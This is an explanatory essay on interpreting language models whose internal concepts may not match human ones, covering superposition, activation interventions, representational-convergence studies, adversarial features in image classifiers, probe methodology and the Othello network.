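# Interpreting a Model's Reasoning When Its Concepts Are Unfamiliar to Humans: Methods and Limits

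## What it means for a model to reason in unfamiliar concepts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers to improve its predictions over a very large body of writing, rather than by specifying the steps for answering a question. The finished model uses whatever method training produced, and the field of interpretability tries to recover that method. Much of this work starts with concepts people already have, as when researchers test whether a model represents truth, refusal, or the name of a city. But a model may also rely on distinctions for which people have no word, or only a misleading one. Researchers then have to work out what the distinction is before they can ask whether it is worrying.

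A concept is a distinction that a person or a model draws and uses, whether or not a word exists for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input, is determined by some function of the machine. "The machine refuses to answer" qualifies, and so does "neuron 1383 fires". This definition is very permissive, since almost any arithmetic on a model's internals would count. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) require that the internal structure track some regularity across contexts and take part in the model's computation in a reproducible way. This stricter definition is more useful for understanding what a model's reasoning depends on.

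### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. From then on, it keeps one such list at every position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of each list as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

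The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information from earlier positions to the current one, so the list at "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The second, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the numbers already in the list, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the set of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position.

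After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers before this step could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anything more sophisticated happens in the middle layers, where the unembedding matrix is least helpful for interpretation. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, the residual stream encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and at the last layer a single multiplication can produce the next word. There is no comparable table for translating the layers in between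 into words.

### Many concepts in one activation

There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to stand for its own concept. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would change the numbers without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore usually look for concepts in directions, meaning particular proportions among all the numbers. They call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept.

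There also seem to be more concepts than numbers to hold them. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and all of them have to communicate through it. The proposed answer is superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation h as a weighted sum,

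h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each w is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and d is larger than the number of dimensions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) suggests a simple example with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), so each lies 120 degrees from the others. Red at strength 2 gives the activation (2, 0). Taking the dot product of the activation with each colour's direction gives 2 for red and −1 for each of the others, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths exactly. If red and green are both at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and each reads as 1, half its true value. If all three are at strength 2, they cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no colour in it.

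The scheme works when few features are active at once, and how much can be recovered depends on the readout method. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is active one time in twenty, a readout that discards negative values recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout recovers 50%, however rare the features are. A poor score from a simple readout is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

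It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks arrange features in triangles, pentagons and similar figures, but said it was very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Some concepts also may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite work that found days of the week laid out around a circle.

### Two places to read, three ways to intervene

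A researcher can look for a model's reasoning in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, or in its activations. The chain of thought is easy to read because it is mostly ordinary language, and later steps can depend on it because each token goes back in as input. But the model runs a full pass through all its layers to produce each token, and that pass can include a good deal of computation that the text leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports internal reasoning that does not appear in the output. The activations contain everything the model computes, but they are not labeled.

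Finding information in an activation does not establish that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change the activation partway through a run and observe the effect on the output. Suppose the text is "The capital of the country that won the 1998 men's World Cup is". The answer depends on an intermediate idea, France, that appears in neither the text nor the answer. Suppose also that a hypothetical model's activations have three numbers, which measure France, Italy, and "a capital city comes next", in that order. The unembedding matrix scores "Paris" as the sum of the first and third numbers, and "Rome" as the sum of the second and third.

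| Intervention | What the researcher does | Activation | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (3, 0, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| Removing | sets France to zero | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Swapping | exchanges France and Italy | (0, 3, 2) | 2 | 5 |
| Steering | adds 4 units of Italy | (3, 4, 2) | 5 | 6 |

Removing a concept, also called ablation, tests whether the answer depended on it. Swapping it for another concept is a stronger test, because the swap should produce one particular new answer while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Steering is probably the weakest of the three as evidence about what the model had been doing. If we steer toward Italy when the model is representing France, France is still present and Italy just has a larger effect on the output. Strong enough steering will also change most outputs.

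Readings can mislead when directions overlap. If the Italy direction is tilted to (0.6, 0.8, 0), a reading along it gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, even though the original activation contains no Italy. A researcher who tries to remove Italy by subtracting 1.8 units of that direction ends up with (1.92, −1.44, 2), which unintentionally cuts France by about a third. If the model's answer then changes, the researcher will wrongly attribute the change to removing Italy.

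### Human concepts and machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. It represents this difference as two overlapping sets, H for the concepts humans have and M for those the machine has. Its example of something in M but not in H comes from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won. The move may have been based on a general pattern on the board that people have yet to understand.

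Hewitt and colleagues distrust apparent overlap between human and machine concepts. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather label it sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that it is a machine concept with some resemblance to a human one. Researchers like to find human-looking concepts in networks, and a familiar name makes it easy to stop checking. Hewitt and colleagues treat interpretability as a communication problem, in which people need ways to refer to the machine's concepts and to convey their own. They propose coining neologisms, new words that both people and models can use.

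One objection is that the gap will close by itself as models get better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman skill should widen it, since no person yet knows how to do what those systems do. This seems right for Go but is less obvious for language models, which learn mostly from human writing. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap there for that reason. A second objection is that existing words are enough if one uses many of them. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may exist for any concept, but argue that without a short word people cannot combine it with others, as they combine "house" into "houseboat" and "courthouse". This concession makes much of M outside H a matter of concepts that lack a short name, which is a milder problem than concepts people cannot grasp.

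In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "alien concepts" only for concepts that no effort or explanation could translate. They conjecture that few or none of these matter to how a model behaves, but say that they offer no argument for this. Pierucci and colleagues lean toward the opposite view and give a counting argument. Finite descriptions can be listed one after another, but the possible properties of an infinite space of internal states cannot, so some properties have no description. A real computer has finitely many states, and N states give 2ᴺ properties, each describable in principle, though most descriptions would be impractically long. The argument is mathematically sound but settles little, because nearly all of those properties are arbitrary and no model uses them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that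 whether a trained model uses any indescribable properties is an empirical question.

Interpretability research has found mostly familiar concepts in models, but its methods would find familiar concepts whatever else the models contained. Most of these methods start from a human label, and researchers commonly judge the others by whether a person can name the results.

### Three kinds of mismatch

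Describing human and model concepts as two overlapping sets is too coarse for practical work because it leaves out how a concept is encoded and how far partly matching concepts agree. A hypothetical example is a model that decides refund requests for an online shop.

A model might represent an ordinary concept in an unfamiliar code. For example, when it detects that a customer is lying about a damaged parcel, it might write "lantern" in its chain of thought where a person would write "lying". Or it might represent the idea in its activations, along a direction nobody has checked. Finding the right translation may take months, but the concept is one people already understand. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for whether a translation is correct. Translating the model's conclusion should give the same result as translating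 the inputs and having a person draw the conclusion, for every input.

In partial overlap, the routes agree on most inputs but disagree on some. Suppose a feature in the refund model is active on 100 test messages, of which 85 are angry, and a researcher labels it "angry customer". The other 15 are polite notes about birthday presents that came late. The feature is also inactive on sarcastic messages. Barbiero and colleagues give a small example of the same mistake, in which someone translates "red" into Latin as *unum* ("one") instead of *rubrum*. Nobody would notice the error if the only example shown were a red numeral 1.

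If a model's concept has no human counterpart, researchers can't translate it into a human concept. For example, the model might respond to a joint pattern in the order of items in a basket, the gaps between purchases and the punctuation of the message, and this pattern might predict whether the shop can resell the returned goods. Researchers can find the feature that represents the pattern, tell when it is active and measure what happens to refunds when they remove it. Pierucci and colleagues call this experimental identification and distinguish it from semantic interpretation, which is saying what the feature means. Researchers can't interpret the feature in this example, and they can't tell from the feature alone whether that is temporary or permanent.

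A missing concept can make known concepts seem to contradict each other. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that getting nearer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveller nearer to both. Both measurements are correct, but they seem contradictory because the traveller lacks the concept of depth.

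### Why a wrong translation can be worse than none

An overseer, meaning whoever decides whether the model's behaviour is acceptable, will treat an unlabelled feature as an open question. Once the feature is labelled "angry customer", the overseer considers the question settled, decides that some leniency toward angry people is tolerable, and has staff review refunds on angry messages. A fraudster who finds that a polite line about a late birthday present works just as well will avoid that review.

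Such a label is hard to catch because it predicts the model's decisions most of the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's own. The explanation "It refunds angry customers" could predict the model's outputs well for a long time without matching its intermediate steps.

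Research on how people take advice from AI suggests that the overseer's confidence would also be a poor guide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reviews work in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. One possible reason, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes from cognitive science, is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence without weighing its content. The people in these experiments were using AI advice, not auditing a model's internals, so the evidence applies to overseers only by analogy, and specialists may well be warier.

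A rough translation can still be useful. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that explanations improve people's decisions about when to rely on an AI if they show where and why it might fail. For example, if an overseer knows that the label "angry customer" is right in 85 of 100 cases, and that the concept it describes also activates for late presents but not for sarcasm, the overseer can tell which refunds to check by hand.

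## How far models' concepts differ from human ones

The further a model's concepts are from human ones, the more often a label like "angry customer" will mislead an overseer. If the two mostly coincide, testing for concepts that already have names will identify many of the model's concepts. Otherwise, such tests will tend to return the nearest human word, and researchers will need methods that can find unnamed concepts. Researchers disagree about how closely the two match, and much of their evidence is about whether models resemble one another, which is a slightly different question.

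### Natural abstractions and alien ontologies

The optimistic position is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes it as the idea that basic features of the world lead almost any cognitive system to the same ontology, the set of categories it uses to model the world. Trees, for example, share so many properties that any system that has to predict a forest saves effort by grouping them together.

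Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, contrasts the natural abstraction view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expects a capable AI's ontology to be alien at least in the places that matter. As Wentworth describes it, the disagreement is mostly about how long a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms would be. On Yudkowsky's view, such a translation may exist but be too long for anyone to specify precisely enough. Interpretability would then produce rough correlations that fail in new situations, and better tools would not fix this. If natural abstraction holds, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

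A commenter under the post, whom those replying treat as Yudkowsky, makes a less sweeping claim. The commenter expects an AI to have recognisable thoughts about electrons, less recognisable ones about actions, and the strangest ones about anything reflective. Reflective concepts are those whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". A system with nothing like effort might sort problems by which methods work on them, and have no general notion of "easy". The commenter considers human values heavily reflective too, and guesses that more of the disagreement with Wentworth is about whether training can point an AI at a chosen goal at all, even if a short translation exists.

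One reply is that a system that predicts people has to model what they value, so it will represent human values fairly explicitly. This is persuasive about how a model represents people, but it leaves open which concepts the model uses for its own plans and processing.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* instead distinguishes concepts by subject matter. It argues that perceptual concepts such as "dog" are unlikely to become alien as systems improve, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It predicts alien concepts in fundamental physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own, and in specialised activities, since nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without first having chess. On either account, the size of the mismatch varies by domain. These are all arguments from plausibility, and measurements are harder to find.

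### Measuring whether two models are alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This is the claim that researchers have tested most.

Comparing two models' activations number by number is no use, because the lists have different lengths and arbitrary coordinates. Researchers instead run both models on the same items and compare which items each model places close together. Huh and colleagues use mutual nearest neighbours. For an item i, the score is

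score(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) is the set of k items nearest to i in one model, B(i) is the same set in the other, and the bars count the items in both sets. The overall score is the average over all items. Suppose k is 3, and one model places a photo of a beagle nearest to a terrier, a wolf and a fox. If the other model's neighbours are a terrier, a wolf and a kennel, the score is 2/3. Two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1) on n items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

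Researchers can compare an image model with a language model by giving the first a picture and the second its caption. Huh and colleagues did this with 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and found that language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. The scores reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

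Their theoretical argument starts from learners that pull together observations that occur together. Under idealized conditions, such a learner makes the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these statistics would be the same in pictures as in text, and both learners would arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

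Even if the argument is entirely correct, it implies only that models' concepts will become more like each other, and more like human concepts where those follow the same statistics. In one direct check, the distances between 20 colour words in language models trained on text alone roughly matched how people perceive the colours. This is encouraging, but colour is about as favourable a case as one could choose.

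### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 found

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking result in favour. It describes a translator between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single list of numbers. The translator was trained on embeddings from both models, but never on the same passage embedded by both. It learned to map the two sets into a common space where a second network could not distinguish them, while ensuring that translating an embedding into the other model's format and back returned the original. On texts like its training data, the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

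On hospital records, accuracy dropped sharply for many pairs of models, in one case from 84% to 1%. Another pair stayed at 100%, but those two models were so similar that copying the numbers across without translation had already worked on the original texts. The translator had trained only on general questions and encyclopedia passages, so the failures may come from the translator rather than from differences in how the models represent medicine. The results still show that text models share enough structure for a program to find it without being given the correspondences.

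Other work found errors in the measurements. A common alternative to counting neighbours is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' similarities across all pairs of items and gives a score from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA rises with the number of values in each activation vector, even when two representations are unrelated, because chance similarity is greater when there are many values and few items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to give deeper models higher scores. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge when they do not.

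Gröger and colleagues correct the similarity score by shuffling the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, recomputing the score many times, and finding a threshold t that the shuffled scores rarely exceed. The corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if the raw score s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. In 204 pairings of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

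Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is as fine-grained as it seems. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is the nearest 1%, so two models can agree simply because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between one image model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, an image model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between image and language models was stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, and that amounts to agreement about broad categories.

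Poor captions explain part of this gap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that correcting for noise in captions changes which models rank as most aligned. But when Koepke and colleagues tried much longer captions, the improvement levelled off at 100–250 words. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the rival findings conflict because they use different criteria of alignment. That seems right, so "models are converging" has no definite meaning until someone names the criterion.

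### Similar geometry and shared concepts

Suppose two refund models group a sample of messages in exactly the same way, and every angry message in the sample is in capital letters. One model could be tracking anger and the other capital letters, and their neighbour score would still be 1. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises it against the Platonic hypothesis, because similar internal structure does not settle what that structure represents. Separating the two concepts would require angry messages in lower case, but computing a similarity score doesn't involve looking for such messages.

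High scores can also hide differences. In one of the comparisons by Koepke and colleagues, three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Two models could differ completely on a concept that lies in another direction without changing the score much, and there is no reason to expect the concepts an overseer worries about to lie in the top three. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because two models may both have the concept "car" and differ only in whether pose or make counts for more.

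Models can also encode a problem similarly and then process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

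The CKA score of 0.875 is weak evidence of convergence, since the study used uncorrected CKA on fairly few problems, and in a control, models with random weights scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The drop in late layers is harder to dismiss, because a model's activations are as long there as in early layers, so width alone should not produce it. Late layers may differ partly because they prepare output in each model's own vocabulary, but the result is still a reason not to assume that models that encode a problem similarly also reason about it similarly.

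Usama and Chang also trained probes on one model to predict whether another model would be right. The probes were 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the protocol. Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that the models share information they do not use. But the probes beat guessing by only about three percentage points, so there may not have been much shared information to remove.

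### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence for divergence is older and comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier makes these errors because it responds to real patterns in the data. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the classifier. The paper defined a feature as useful but non-robust if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, but a tiny alteration to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation.

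To test this, they took each training image, chose a new label, and altered the image imperceptibly until a standard classifier gave it that label. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat" but still look like a dog to people. They trained a new classifier on these images and labels, then tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
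|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The random version may contain a little visible information about the new label. In the fixed version, a classifier that learned from anything a person could see would choose the wrong class and do worse than guessing. The new classifier must therefore have learned from patterns that people could not see and that also occur in ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

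Later work narrowed this conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained other kinds of models on images that contained only non-robust features. On one dataset, a classifier trained with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. A model trained by contrastive learning, which doesn't use labels, kept 7.4%, and a diffusion model kept 14.1%. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one way of training.

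Superposition may also explain the vulnerability, because a small change can disturb one feature through its overlap with others, even if no invisible concept is involved. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in synthetic settings, the share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' feature arrangements became more alike. It is less clear how interference alone would produce the accuracies in the table. The two explanations are compatible. In a synthetic dataset where the right answer was known, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that training against attacks made models drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer features to superpose. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use no feature of the data and only exploit blind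 spots in one particular model.

People may also be somewhat sensitive to these alterations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the alterations influence human judgments. But this influence falls well short of showing that people and networks share a concept. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks about adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for how they chose the images and the possible answers.

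*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) considers whether such patterns are real features of the world or artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It carries information about where the light was, but the lens helped to make it and it isn't part of the scene. But birds with a fourth type of colour receptor see real markings in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner suggests working out which design choices produce a pattern, checking whether quite different methods also find it, and testing whether acting on it changes anything in the world.

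Li and colleagues in effect checked this with different methods, and their results favour the artefact interpretation, at least for these classifiers. This matters more for whether to trust a classifier than for how to describe it, because an accurate account of a classifier's reasoning has to include any artefact it depends on.

### What human text does, and where it runs out

The classifiers in these experiments learned from pictures and a short list of labels, so nothing in their training favored patterns that people notice. Training on text does favor such patterns, because tracking the distinctions writers draw helps a language model predict text. Some evidence suggests that the kind of data matters a great deal. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of photographs and compared how each model ordered captions within a single category. The orderings correlated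 at 0.94–0.98, even across model families. Language and vision models agreed much less, although the captions described the same scenes the photographs showed. This counts against a strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world alone should determine the finer distinctions models draw.

Even when language models share concepts, those concepts may not be human ones. Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers of different designs tend to learn similar non-robust features, which people could not see. They use this to explain why an attack on one classifier often works on another. Language models trained on much the same text could likewise converge on statistical regularities in writing that no writer noticed.

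Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results such as a correct answer, further weakens the argument from text. It can reinforce any internal distinction that leads to reward, whether or not a person would draw it. A language model begins this stage with concepts it learned from text, so those concepts seem more likely to drift gradually than to be replaced entirely, but the similarity studies above did not measure this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored even in models that predict the results of actions.

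The argument does not apply to systems that never learned from human text. Huh and colleagues exempt narrow systems, such as protein-structure predictors, from their hypothesis, because a system may do well at a single task by using shortcuts detached from the rest of reality. Buckner speculates that protein models succeed by using patterns that span a whole chain of amino acids and that people cannot grasp. Researchers have extracted chess concepts that were new to grandmasters from AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself.

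The evidence supports a large overlap between language models' concepts and human ones in broad categories and everyday subject matter, so it is reasonable to start by testing for concepts that have names. Anthropic's finding that some silent reasoning contains readable words also supports this. The evidence does not show that a named concept has the same boundaries in the model as in people, and it is thinnest for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning and for domains where models outperform people. The similarity studies relied mostly on captions, short passages and exam-style problems, which contain very little about effort, understanding or a model's own plans. According to the comment attributed to Yudkowsky, the gap should be largest for these reflective concepts.

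## Testing for a concept that already has a name

The standard tool for finding a named concept in a model is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a human-labelled property from the model's activations. Probes use so little compute that companies can run them on live traffic. But they are easy to misread, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after.

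### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the refund model represents anger. People first label a few thousand customer messages as angry (1) or not (0). The researcher runs each message through the model and saves an activation h from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all of them. A linear probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

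where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that the message is angry. With w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and h = (2, 0.5), the sum is 1.5 and p is 0.82. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only w and b, to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the human label. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The finished w is a direction in activation space, so a probe that works also supplies a candidate feature for anger.

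The researcher then tests the probe on held-out messages from the same collection and on shifted data, such as messages from a different shop. The second test is usually much harder. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict how well language learners write. Their agreement with human grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.587 on held-out texts and 0.379 on shifted ones. Their advantage over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, apparently because the probes had used cues such as topic.

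The same problem arises in commercial systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because a malicious paragraph barely changes an average taken over a very long prompt. One of their new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

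### What the probe learns by itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task on its own, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a fixed random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

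| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

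*Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggests a weakness in control tasks, which assume that activations contain no information about the random labels. But those labels depend on the word, and activations do contain information about the word. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily words can be told apart at that layer.

Later studies adapt the control to the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a chain of thought would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain recovered it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.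 It compared the real and control probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The real probes scored higher in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, because that many random combinations of the inputs usually contain enough information to reconstruct the numbers. They suggest also predicting the activations from the concept. At a width of 1,024, the two numbers explained about 99% of the variation in activations in a suitably trained network and about 20% in a random one.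 This test is probably too strict for language models, where any one concept shares the activation with thousands of others. A simpler precaution is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.

### The Othello network

A network that plays the board game Othello shows how much can depend on the choice of labels. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must flip at least one opposing disc by trapping it between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they left every game that began with one of the four opening moves out of the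 training data, the rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error on an untrained network. A non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Its error on the untrained network was still about 25%, so its extra capacity did not explain the improvement. They concluded that the network had a non-linear representation of the board.

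To check whether the network used this representation, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

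*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network with different labels. It labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" otherwise. Always guessing each square's most likely state would have been right 61.8% of the time.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
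|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Simple algebra shows why a linear probe failed on the original labels. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe that reads these two features computes am + bt + c. The scores of the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, as do those of the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the probe can't score both black cases higher than both white ones. A non-linear probe can compute whether m and t are equal, so it was doing part of the conversion from the network's concept to a human one.

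With the new labels, the intervention only required adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. But the more complicated intervention using black and white had worked almost as well, so its success hadn't shown that colour was the network's own concept. The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that the readout is simple and that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

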